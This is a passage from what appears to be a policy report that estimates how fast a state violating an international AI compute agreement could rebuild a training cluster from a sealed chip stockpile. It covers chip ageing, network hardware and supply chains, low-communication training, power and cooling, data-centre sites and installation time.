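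Suppose the world has one million H100-equivalents and a state seals 100,000 of them. After five years of high losses, 86,000 still work. Suppose also that each year, wherever an agreement allows it, world capacity doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. The capacity growth rate is close to what Forethought's figures for Plan A imply for 2033 to 2040, and the algorithmic rate is the one Scher and colleagues use.

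| What the agreement allows | What the surviving chips can train, as a number of chips at the time of sealing | Share of world capacity after five years |
|---|---|---|
| New chips and better algorithms | 21 million | 0.3% |
| New chips only | 86,000 | 0.3% |
| Better algorithms only | 21 million | 9% |
| Neither | 86,000 | 9% |

The figure of 21 million is an extrapolation and may well be too high. Researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, and an agreement would limit those experiments. Some improvements also rely on features that old chips lack. The H100, for example, has no hardware for the 4-bit number formats that newer chips support. But if ageing causes a yearly loss of 2 percent, algorithms need to improve by only just over 2 percent a year to outweigh it.

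The middle column matters most to other states if they fear a model with a particular dangerous ability, and algorithmic progress has the largest effect there. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after five years the surviving chips could train in less than four hours a model that originally took the full reference cluster 29 days. About 400 working chips, few enough to hide easily, could do the training that once required 100,000.

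The last column matters most to a state that mainly fears falling behind a rival. Hardware growth has the largest effect there, and after five years a violator that reopened its stockpile would add very little to the world's total. This changes if the violator alone uses better algorithms, as it might under Plan A by adopting ones the consortium had banned.

Plan A is closest to the first row, and Forethought's preferred ban on further building would move Plan A towards the third. The MIRI draft is closer to the second row, or to the fourth if the parties adopted its fallback ban on new AI chips.

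With both frozen, ageing is the only one of these effects left, and it could increase the stockpile's share of the world's working chips. Chips in daily use would wear out and nobody could replace them. If 10 percent of the running chips failed each year, which is also an assumption, the 900,000 outside the stockpile would fall to about 531,000 after five years. The sealed chips would then make up 14 percent of the working total, up from 10 percent when inspectors sealed them.

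## Rebuilding the network between the chips

A state that moved its 100,000 accelerators to a warehouse has to find switches, cables and optical parts to connect them all before it can train a large model, even if every accelerator still works.

### Why training needs fast links

Engineers divide a training run in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits a single calculation among accelerators, which swap partial results many times in each training step. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the model to different accelerators. Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a copy of the model and a share of the data, and the groups combine their updates to the model after each step.

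These methods need different links. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Meta's experience, explains that processors usually have to wait for tensor-parallel traffic, so engineers keep it on the fastest links, those of the scale-up network. Data-parallel traffic is larger, but most of it can travel while the processors are calculating, so it goes over the slower scale-out network. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the other accelerators in its server, but only about 50 through its network card, which runs at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

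In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded real training runs and used a model to calculate how long each step would take on other networks. For Llama 70B on 128 accelerators, dropping the scale-out links from 200 to 100 Gb/s roughly doubled the time per step, and dropping them to 20 Gb/s made it nearly 30 times longer. Grok-1, on 4,096 accelerators, barely slowed down because calculation took up most of its time. The model leaves out congestion, so steps could take longer on real networks.

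When Bonato and colleagues raised the delay on each message from 4 microseconds to a millisecond, roughly what 200 kilometres of fibre adds, Grok-1's time per training step rose from about 11 seconds to 31. Spreading an ordinary training run over distant sites can therefore be slow even with plenty of bandwidth.

Engineers can partly design around slow links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes training on H800s, an export version of the H100 with less than half its scale-up bandwidth. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training and changed the model so that it sent each token to at most four servers. But its cluster had only slightly more than 2,000 accelerators, and the workaround required a model designed for that hardware.

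### What stays attached in storage

The owner of complete racks needs only scale-out switches, transceivers and fibre, because the racks usually contain their network cards and the scale-up network. The scale-up network joins 72 accelerators in newer Nvidia racks.

For 100,000 loose H100s, the owner would need 12,500 eight-chip servers and 100,000 network cards as well as the scale-out network. If technicians had also taken the accelerators off their boards, the owner would also need 12,500 new boards with the scale-up switches on them. Only Nvidia supplies those switches. Broadcom sells a switch chip for scale-up networks, the Tomahawk Ultra, but it uses Ethernet and can't replace the links built into an H100.

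### The equipment for the reference cluster

Large clusters usually arrange their switches in a three-tier tree. In a full-bandwidth tree, all accelerators can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. The number of switches needed depends on the number of accelerators (N) and the number of ports on each switch (k).

Each bottom switch connects half its k ports to accelerators and half to the middle tier, so N accelerators need 2N/k bottom switches. The middle tier passes the same traffic upwards, so it needs another 2N/k. Top switches use every port to connect downwards, so N/k are enough. The total is 5N/k switches. There are N links below each of the three tiers, making 3N in total, and each optical link needs a transceiver at both ends.

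*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) treats 128 ports as a realistic switch size. With N = 100,000 and k = 128, the reference cluster needs about 3,900 switches, 300,000 links and up to 600,000 transceivers. The formula matches DeepSeek's figures for a network of 64-port switches, with 65,536 endpoints and 5,120 switches.

Few builders pay for full bandwidth throughout the network. Si and colleagues report that Meta's network for more than 100,000 accelerators has 2.8 times as much bandwidth below its middle tier as above it. Meta's network for Llama 3 had seven times as much. *MixNet* (2025) notes that copper cables can also replace optical links over the few metres between a server and a switch in the same rack.

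Another option is to build several separate networks, called planes, and connect each of a server's eight accelerators to a different one. Each plane is small enough to need only two tiers of switches. DeepSeek used this design with 64-port switches. The reference cluster would need 256-port switches, which builders could make with Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric*, that chip handles 102,400 Gb/s, enough for 256 ports at 400 Gb/s.

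| Network for 100,000 accelerators | Switches | Links | Transceivers, all links optical | Transceivers, copper inside racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, full bandwidth, 128 ports | 3,900 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Same, 2.8 times less bandwidth at the top | 2,900 | 236,000 | 471,000 | 271,000 |
| Same, seven times less bandwidth at the top | 2,600 | 214,000 | 429,000 | 229,000 |
| Two tiers, eight planes, 256 ports | 1,200 | 200,000 | 400,000 | Mostly too far for copper |

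Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Opus* (2026) lists a 400 Gb/s transceiver at $719, so 600,000 would cost about $430 million. By comparison, 100,000 H100s would be worth roughly $3.1 billion, based on Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16.

### Who makes the parts

China leads in assembling transceivers. In the first quarter of 2026, the Chinese company Innolight earned 34 percent of world revenue from data-centre optical parts, and all Chinese companies together earned about 60 percent, according to the market research firm Cignal AI (2026). TrendForce, another research firm, estimates that Chinese companies have 56 percent of manufacturing capacity (reported by I-Connect007).

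Those companies depend on foreign components. The lasers used for longer links come from only a few suppliers, and DRAMeXchange names Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Broadcom, all American or Japanese. According to Semiconductor Today, Broadcom, Sumitomo, Coherent and Taiwan's LandMark and LuxNet together have about 74 percent of production capacity for another type of laser, which shines continuously while a separate part encodes the data. Most fast transceivers also contain a signal-processing chip, usually from Marvell or Broadcom.

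American companies also lead in switch chips. The Machine Behind AI, an online book, estimates that Broadcom has 70 to 90 percent of the market for Ethernet switches in cloud data centres, where it competes with Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco. The range is wide and the source is weak, but Martin Vallo, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, agrees that the United States leads in these chips. Huawei designs its own switch chips, though export controls limit where it can have advanced chips made.

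The reference cluster's full-bandwidth network would take about 1 percent, or four days' worth, of the transceivers of 400 Gb/s or faster shipped worldwide in 2025. Vallo, in *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, puts those shipments at more than 55 million. In *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025), TrendForce expected shipments of 800 Gb/s and faster models to rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026.

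Buyers nevertheless wait a long time. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that delivery times for some lasers extended beyond 2027, partly because Nvidia had reserved capacity. By August 2026, demand for fast optical parts exceeded supply by roughly 30 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX*. In Nikkei Asia's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech*, a manager at one transceiver maker said that a single client's forecast to 2028 would fill about 20 new production lines, when the company had three. The switch maker Arista has warned of delivery times beyond 52 weeks, according to Fierce Network's *'AI tailwind' keeps Arista at No. 1 spot in data center switching*.

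These delays come mostly from waiting behind other buyers' orders. A government that could move its order to the front would need only a few days' worth of the world's production, plus time for shipping. An agreement would also affect the wait. Under Plan A, the amount of hardware would keep growing and other buyers would still compete for parts. Under the MIRI draft, demand might collapse, which would make parts easy to buy at first but might force some factories to close later.

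### How long an order would take

The United States could give its order priority over those of its own cloud companies, which Cignal AI estimates buy over 60 percent of Innolight's output. It could probably collect the parts in one to three months if trade continued. Collecting them would be harder if the breakout led China, and perhaps Japan and other US allies, to stop deliveries.

Applied Optoelectronics, a small American supplier, earned $81 million from data-centre optical parts in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, and at $719 per transceiver, it would need about seven months to make the 271,000 transceivers for a network like Meta's, and 16 months to make 600,000. This assumes that it made nothing else and kept its foreign supplies. Larger American companies could help, but Cignal AI notes that Coherent does some of its manufacturing in China and that Lumentum only recently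 returned to making complete transceivers.

The same problem could arise without a breakout. The US government is reportedly drafting a ban on new Chinese transceivers, although Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, noted in September that regulators had not announced one. Cignal AI thinks it would take years to replace the Chinese manufacturers, but that estimate is for the whole market, and a violator needs only enough transceivers for one cluster.

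Assembly would be easier for China. At the same price, Innolight's quarterly revenue corresponds to about 3.6 million transceivers, so it could make 600,000 in roughly two weeks if it had the components. A Chinese breakout would therefore depend on stocks of foreign lasers and signal-processing chips. Some designs remove the signal-processing chip and have the switch process the signal instead, but they only suit shorter links and certain switches.

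Switches would probably be the larger problem for China. Suppose its factories could supply only switch chips that handle 25,600 Gb/s, which Broadcom first sold around 2020. A switch with one of these chips has 64 ports at 400 Gb/s, and three full-bandwidth tiers of these switches can connect only 65,536 accelerators. A fourth tier would raise the total to about 10,900 switches. China could instead reduce the bandwidth in the upper tiers. *RailX* (2025) describes a design that connects about 200,000 accelerators through three tiers of 64-port switches, with far less bandwidth between distant groups.

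| How the state gets its scale-out network | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Takes parts from ordinary data centres | 1–2 months | 1–3 months |
| Buys with priority while trade continues | 1–3 months | 1–3 months |
| Waits in the 2026 queue | Often over a year | Often over a year |
| Makes the parts after losing foreign supplies | 6–18 months | 2–4 months with stockpiled components, otherwise probably over a year |

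The times are rough judgements that exclude network testing and assume complete racks. Loose accelerators would also need servers and network cards, and China would find missing NVLink switches very hard to replace because Nvidia is the only supplier. If the accelerators had come off their boards, that could easily add a year.

### Taking parts from ordinary data centres

A violator may not have to order new switches and transceivers, because the same parts already connect the servers behind websites, banks and cloud services. American data centres almost certainly contain several times what the reference cluster needs, since the world bought 55 million fast transceivers in 2025 alone. China probably has enough too, though its older sites may have slower parts.

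IEEE ComSoc describes replacing a transceiver as a two-minute job, so a hundred technicians working 40 hours a week could pull out 600,000 in five weeks. Finding compatible parts, removing the switches and laying new fibre would take longer. The government would also have to close or slow some services, which might reveal its plans.

Slower parts are still useful. McClure and colleagues write that 100 Gb/s was the usual upper limit in a traditional data centre when Google introduced its TPU v4. Bonato and colleagues estimate that training Llama 70B would take twice as long over such links as over 200 Gb/s ones. If the reference cluster's run to 10²⁶ FLOP also doubled, from 29 days to 58, the violator would lose a month. It would do better to start on the slow network than to wait three months for a fast one, and it could replace the switches as new ones arrived.

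A state short of switch chips could use optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre to another without reading the data. *Opus* proposes replacing all the ordinary scale-out switches with them, and in simulations the resulting network's performance was close to that of a conventional one. Each accelerator still needs a transceiver, and the switches must change their connections as training moves from one kind of traffic to another. The design would be risky for a government in a hurry because few engineers have used it at this scale.

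### Training with little communication

Better algorithms can reduce the need for a network. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, several groups of accelerators each hold a full copy of the model. Each group trains its copy on different data for many steps without exchanging data with the others. It then sends the total change in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an optimiser uses the average change to update the shared model. The groups start again from the updated version. If they communicate every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data.

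In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let groups of chips train without waiting for one another. Each group sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and sends updates back. The researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters across eight groups, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. It averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 with ordinary training.

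*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports higher perplexity when communication is less frequent. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

| Test | Reduction in communication | Ordinary training | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, eight groups, text score | About 100 times | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Small language model, two machines, contact every 128 steps, perplexity | About 2,100 times | 34.13 | 35.35 |
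| Same, contact every 512 steps | About 8,500 times | 34.13 | 36.37 |

Perplexity rose by 3.6 percent when the machines communicated every 128 steps and by 6.6 percent when they communicated every 512. But with four machines, communicating every 128 steps gave slightly better results than ordinary training, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

The method has other advantages for a stockpile. Douillard and colleagues combined two types of TPU in one run. The slowest groups were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers then added further variation. They found no loss of quality compared with making every group wait for the slowest. A violator could mix accelerators of different ages in the same way. Douillard and colleagues also simulated 150,000 chips that each failed about once a year. Eight independent groups kept 98 percent of their capacity doing useful work, compared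 with 88 percent for ordinary training that drops failed machines. Accelerators that had spent years in storage might fail more often, which would increase the benefit.

The main doubt is whether the method works for much larger models. Douillard and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would normally train one with around a trillion. They report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but nobody has published a test at a hundred times their largest size. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) adds that most earlier studies measured how well models predicted text and seldom checked how well the models performed useful tasks after further training.

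If it did work at that size, connecting the groups would be easy. Suppose the reference cluster is split into 16 groups of 6,250 accelerators, and each group sends a trillion parameters in 16-bit form every 24 steps. If a step takes ten seconds, each group sends 2 terabytes every four minutes, or about 67 Gb/s, which one ordinary 100 Gb/s link could carry.

Each group would still need a fast internal network. With two tiers of 128-port switches and copper inside the racks, the 16 groups would need about 2,300 switches and 200,000 transceivers in total, not many fewer than the cheapest three-tier design. Low-communication training would therefore save few parts, but it would let a violator use 16 smaller buildings instead of finding one site for the whole cluster.

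### Removing only the network

An agreement could remove only the scale-out network and let owners keep running their accelerators. Small groups of chips could still serve users, and the parties would give up equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions. If inspectors stored the switches nearby, a violator could put them back within weeks. Destroying them would force the violator to find new ones, but it might need only a month or two to take parts from ordinary data centres.

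Destroying the scale-up network would probably cause a longer delay, because ordinary data centres have no NVLink switches to take. It would also harm lawful users more, because large models need several accelerators to answer a single request, and without fast links between them answers would be slow or expensive.

Low-communication training also weakens the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart propose for groups of 128 accelerators. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, which a group could send over a 1 Gb/s outside connection in 19 minutes. If each step took ten seconds and the groups exchanged data every 500 steps, they would have 83 minutes for each exchange, so the limit would hardly slow them.

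A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch the same transfer to 31 hours but would still be enough for text. If each accelerator produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, the group would send about 4 megabits per second. But *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* also describes a method that uses compression to cut traffic by a further factor of 14 in the test with two machines, with almost no additional loss. A similar saving would reduce the 31 hours to just over two. The reference cluster would contain almost 800 such groups, far more than the 16 in Douillard and colleagues' largest test, so the quality of the resulting model is very uncertain. Inspectors would still be wise to set the limit close to what users need and lower it as compression improves.

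## Power, cooling and buildings

A state with 100,000 working accelerators and a complete network still needs a building that can power and cool them. Companies already have this problem. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that chips might sit in inventory because he had too few "warm shells", or buildings with power and cooling ready. A violator's accelerators would also sit unused until it had such buildings, whether they came from a sealed warehouse or straight from a factory.

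### How electricity gets in and heat gets out

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. Its *Colossus 1* estimates that the first 100,000 H100-equivalents at the first large site of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, needed 139 MW for the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads typically add about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which would bring the total to about 180 MW. Newer chips need less power, and at the rate that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives for xAI's second site, the same capacity would take about 110 MW. The reference cluster's upper figure of 150 MW lies between these two estimates.

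A site of this size usually draws electricity from a high-voltage line. Power transformers in a substation lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of large breakers and switches, divides the current among circuits and cuts off any that develop a fault. Smaller transformers near the halls lower the voltage again before cables carry the power to the racks.

Batteries and generators cover interruptions in grid power. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes how an uninterruptible power supply switches the site to batteries almost instantly when the grid voltage dips. The batteries typically last about five minutes, which gives diesel generators time to take over.

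Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. An ordinary rack uses about 10 kilowatts (kW), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and fans and air conditioners can remove that much heat. Nvidia's newer racks of 72 accelerators use more than 100 kW each, too much for air alone, so liquid coolant takes the heat from the chips and passes it to water. The water carries the heat outdoors to chillers. Air-cooled chillers work like refrigerators, with fans that blow outside air over their coils, while water-cooled chillers pass the heat to a tower, where some of the water evaporates.

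Most of this equipment stays behind when the accelerators leave:

| Part | Racks removed | Site switched off for years | Hall converted to ordinary servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Stays, unless the utility reassigns the capacity | Same | In use |
| Transformers and switchgear | Stay | Stay, but need testing | In use |
| Batteries and generators | Stay | Generators need servicing, batteries need replacing | In use |
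| Power cables to the racks | Stay | Stay | Owner may have replaced them with lighter ones |
| Liquid-cooling pipes | Stay, but need draining and drying | May clog or corrode | Owner may have removed them |
| Chillers and cooling towers | Stay | Need servicing | In use, perhaps fewer of them |

These entries are judgements because nobody seems to have surveyed mothballed AI data halls. Age is probably a small problem for the heavy electrical equipment. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* notes that many large transformers already run beyond their intended lifespans.

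Resale is a bigger threat. An agreement that idled AI sites might create a surplus of optical transceivers, but utilities and power plants would still want transformers. The owner of an empty hall would have good reason to sell its transformers, and the utility to promise the site's grid capacity to a new customer.

### Waiting for equipment and a grid connection

Large transformers are among the slowest parts to get. Average delivery times rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* reports average delivery times in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for large transformers, 143 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear.

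Estimates from 2026 of the wait for transformers vary. The consultancy PwC found waits of up to four years for high-capacity units (pv magazine, 2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest. Data centres also use smaller transformers that stand outside on concrete pads, for which Giga Energy, a vendor, gives more than 40 weeks. Demand is still growing, and Hubbell, an equipment supplier, said in October 2026 that data centres' purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80 percent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026).

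As with transceivers, most of the wait for a transformer is time spent in the order queue. Rystad expected factories to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of transformer capacity in 2026, with the United States adding the most. One GVA supplies roughly a gigawatt, so the reference cluster needs a few tenths of a GVA, well under 1 percent of the addition. A government could take transformers meant for another customer or move them from an existing substation, if their voltage and size suited the site.

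Making new transformers without imports would be harder for the United States. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* reports that only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel that conventional transformer cores require.

A site can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, but large gas turbines are scarce too. The International Energy Agency (IEA) warned in 2025 that deliveries took several years, according to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that orders rose by 70 percent that year. It also finds that a data centre relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. A site with 150 MW of demand would therefore need 195 to 255 MW of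 generators.

No comparable survey of cooling plant seems to exist. The best evidence is indirect and comes from xAI, which installed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, within about six months of clearing land at its second site. Cooling therefore doesn't have to take longer than the electrical work, at least for a buyer with xAI's money and suppliers.

Grid connections in the United States can take far longer than any of this equipment. In northern Virginia, the country's densest cluster of data centres, the wait can be up to a decade, according to BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*, which cites the IEA. Latitude Media reports that new transmission lines take up to eight years in advanced economies. By mid-2025, large users had asked to connect more than 108 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid, but Eliahou Ontiveros and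 colleagues point out that such lists are full of duplicates, which can make queues look longer than they are.

These waits apply to customers who follow the rules. The reference cluster would use about 0.02 percent of the United States' peak demand of 745 gigawatts. The country has enough electricity, but getting it to one building is difficult. A government willing to cut off a large aluminium smelter, which can draw several hundred megawatts, could skip the queue and build beside the smelter's substation.

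Published connection times for China are hard to find, so any comparison relies on indirect evidence. According to Epoch AI, 30 gigawatts would be about 5 percent of average power generation in the United States but only 2.5 percent in China. State-owned companies run China's grid, which should make it easier for the government to give one site priority.

China also has at least one hall of roughly the right size. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of xAI's second site, or about 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which of Epoch's 2026 figures for xAI one uses. Huawei's chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same computing capacity, so Horinger could probably power the whole reference cluster.

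### The fastest builds

Finke takes two construction times from Epoch AI, both for xAI sites. Colossus 1, the fastest-built frontier facility, took around four months. xAI projected 12 months for Colossus 2, the fastest planned gigawatt site. Epoch published that projection in November 2025, when the site was still far from a gigawatt.

| Site and start of work | Capacity reached | Power for computing equipment | Date | Days from start |
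|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 24 April 2024 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 35 MW | 11 August 2024 | 109 |
| | 100,000 | 139 MW | 2 September 2024 | 131 |
| | 200,000 | 278 MW | 17 February 2025 | 299 |
| Colossus 2, 28 February 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 19 October 2025 | 233 |
| | 556,000 | 490 MW | 6 April 2026 | 402 |
| | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 15 June 2026 | 472 |

Colossus 1 reached exactly the size of the reference cluster in 131 days, slightly longer than the usually quoted 122. Colossus 2 took longer than the expected 12 months to reach a gigawatt. With 30 percent added for overheads, it had about 640 MW in early April 2026 and about 1,230 MW in mid-June, so it passed a gigawatt between 13 and 15.5 months after work began. That would still be close to the fast end of Epoch's range for gigawatt sites, which is 1 to 3.6 years.

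Other builders took longer than xAI. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI take around 15 months to build large training clusters. People had told xAI to expect Colossus 1 to take two years.

xAI saved much of that time by starting with buildings. It put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory, and work on Colossus 2 began beside an existing building. An existing shell doesn't remove all the work, however. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. xAI did all of that at Colossus 1, and adapted the factory, in less time.

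xAI didn't wait for the grid to power Colossus 1. In March 2025, the site already had equipment for 278 MW, but workers hadn't quite finished connecting its second substation, so gas turbines probably supplied much of the shortfall. Epoch writes that xAI may have set up turbines before it had permits for them. Small turbines come on trailers, and a company can rent them without joining the queue for large ones.

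For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. The turbines are on the site of a defunct power plant, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Such sites often still have useful gas pipes and power lines.

A violator might not have these advantages, or xAI's budget. The first 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 cost an estimated $5.3 billion in total. Epoch also measures from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, which leaves out the time xAI spent finding the buildings and ordering equipment. On the other hand, a government can ignore permits, noise complaints and the price of fuel.

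### Three sites for the reference cluster

A violator could return to the original site, take over another data centre or build a new one. The times below are rough judgements and cover only power, cooling and the building.

| Site | Condition | Time until it can run the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Original site | Maintained while switched off | 2–6 weeks |
| | Neglected for years | 2–4 months |
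| Another data centre | Built for AI, with suitable cooling | 2–8 weeks |
| | Built for ordinary servers | 3–8 months |
| New site | Existing building, with generators or a strong grid connection | 4–8 months |
| | Empty land, with government priority | 1–2 years |
| | Empty land, with ordinary queues | Over 2.5 years |

At the original site, technicians would test the transformers and breakers, replace dead batteries, refill the cooling loops and restart the chillers. They could do most of this work in parallel, and spare parts for pumps and fans are ordinary industrial goods. If the utility had given the site's grid capacity to other customers, the government could take it back.

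The site's backup generators could also cover a gap in the power supply, if it had enough of them. At about 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, generating 150 MW would use nearly a million litres a day, which is about 30 tanker lorry loads. That would be expensive and conspicuous but possible for a few weeks, though emergency generators aren't designed to run for months.

Another data centre could house a reference cluster of H100s. Late in 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.7 GW for computing equipment, which would power about 110 such clusters. The fifth-largest, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, had 636 MW and could hold four.

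If such a site still had its own accelerators for permitted work, the state could train on those, and it would make no difference whether the surplus had been stored or destroyed. Changing the user of a working site is quick. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, and Epoch assumes Anthropic began using the site by 1 June.

Ordinary data centres are more common but poorly suited to AI servers. By Epoch's estimate for Colossus 1, each eight-chip H100 server needs about 11 kW, including its share of the network's power, while an ordinary rack position supplies about 10 kW. The cluster would have to spread over about 14,000 positions, compared with about 3,100 if each rack held four servers. The network links would also be longer, so fewer could use copper.

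Training also strains the electrical system more than ordinary computing does, because thousands of accelerators pause and restart together. Their power use can jump by tens of megawatts within a second. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite Google measurements in which the load in an AI data centre varied by 15 MW, compared with 1.5 MW in a cloud data centre. xAI uses large batteries to absorb the swings. Meta's engineers instead gave idle chips dummy calculations to keep consumption steady. This wastes electricity but requires no new equipment, so a violator could do it on the first day.

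Low-communication training would make it much easier to take over commercial data centres, because each of 16 groups would need only about 9 MW, which is within the range of many such sites. The state would have to prepare more sites, but one late site would delay only a sixteenth of the cluster.

**A new site.** The range for an existing building runs from roughly the time xAI took at Colossus 1 to the time it took for the first stage of Colossus 2. Both times included installing the servers, so the buildings alone were probably ready somewhat sooner. A violator without xAI's suppliers would need that extra time.

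On empty land, the builder also has to put up the hall. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, takes about two years to build, though it is roughly ten times the size of the reference cluster. A smaller hall should go up faster, but transformers take just as long to arrive for a small site.

Lawful preparation could shorten any of these times. For example, a state might build an empty hall with a substation and chillers and claim it was for cloud services, though other states might notice the cooling plant.

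These times are the same for stored and newly made chips, which limits how much delay destroying a stockpile can add. If a state has no suitable hall and needs eight months to prepare one, replacement chips that arrive within those eight months don't delay it. Destruction adds delay only if the replacements take longer to arrive than the site takes to prepare.

### When the racks don't fit the hall

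A hall that has power may still be unsuitable for AI racks, because the racks are changing quickly. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. Designers are also replacing the alternating current in data centres with high-voltage direct current.

Old racks could therefore fit badly into new halls. If a 2025 rack draws a quarter of the power of a 2027 rack, a hall designed for 2027 racks could use only a quarter of its electricity when filled with 2025 racks. To draw the same power, the violator would need four times the floor space or several halls. Racks built for alternating current would also need converters, and air-cooled servers would need fans and air ducts that a liquid-cooled hall may lack.

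Old halls may not suit new racks. The reference cluster would fit into about 550 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, which need little space but would overload ordinary power cables and air conditioning. Some weigh more than a pick-up truck, so the floor may need strengthening too. Chips sealed in place would still suit their hall, but a state that destroyed its chips and kept the hall might need new pipes, cables and floors for replacements made ten years later.

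Engineers can usually fix a mismatch, sometimes without stopping the cluster. Between September 2025 and February 2026, xAI replaced the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers. Epoch estimates that the site ran at about three-quarters of its computing capacity early in the change and was back at full capacity by November. A violator could start training with part of the cluster while work on the cooling continued.

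An agreement could make it slower to provide power and cooling for AI chips by removing the transformers and chillers from surplus AI sites. This would delay the use of stored and new chips equally, and selling the equipment to utilities might pay for the work. But the added delay would be small if the state could still take over a powered hall elsewhere. Negotiators would therefore have to count every data centre and large factory with enough electricity, including those that have never held an AI chip.

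## Installation, software and staff

Once a hall has power and cooling, the violator must assemble the crated equipment into a cluster that can sustain training for weeks. Builders have done this quickly with new hardware. NVIDIA (2024) reported that training at Colossus 1 began 19 days after the first rack arrived, but did not say how many of the 100,000 accelerators were used at first. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* describes four halls of 25,000 accelerators each. According to Epoch AI, the first 25,000 were ready on 11 August 2024 and the rest on 2 September. If training started in the first hall on 11 August, the first rack arrived around 23 July and installing all 100,000 took about six weeks.

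Meta took "a matter of months" to assemble 129,000 H100s in five data centres (Meta, 2025). Those buildings were in use, and *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Meta had to move thousands of racks to make room. A violator that took over a busy data centre would have the same extra work.

### From crate to training run

*From bare metal to a 70B model* describes step by step how Imbue, an AI company, prepared 4,088 H100s in 511 servers. Imbue mentions only a "small team" with help from its suppliers, and the accounts of larger clusters don't give staff numbers either, so the staffing figures below are guesses.

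*xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, gives 64 accelerators per rack. At that density, the reference cluster would fill about 1,560 racks, and xAI must have finished more than 50 racks a day to add its last 75,000 accelerators in three weeks. The network needs another 200,000 to 300,000 links. If a technician takes five minutes to connect and check each one, 150 people could finish in about four weeks. They could start on the first rows while other crews were still filling the last rows.

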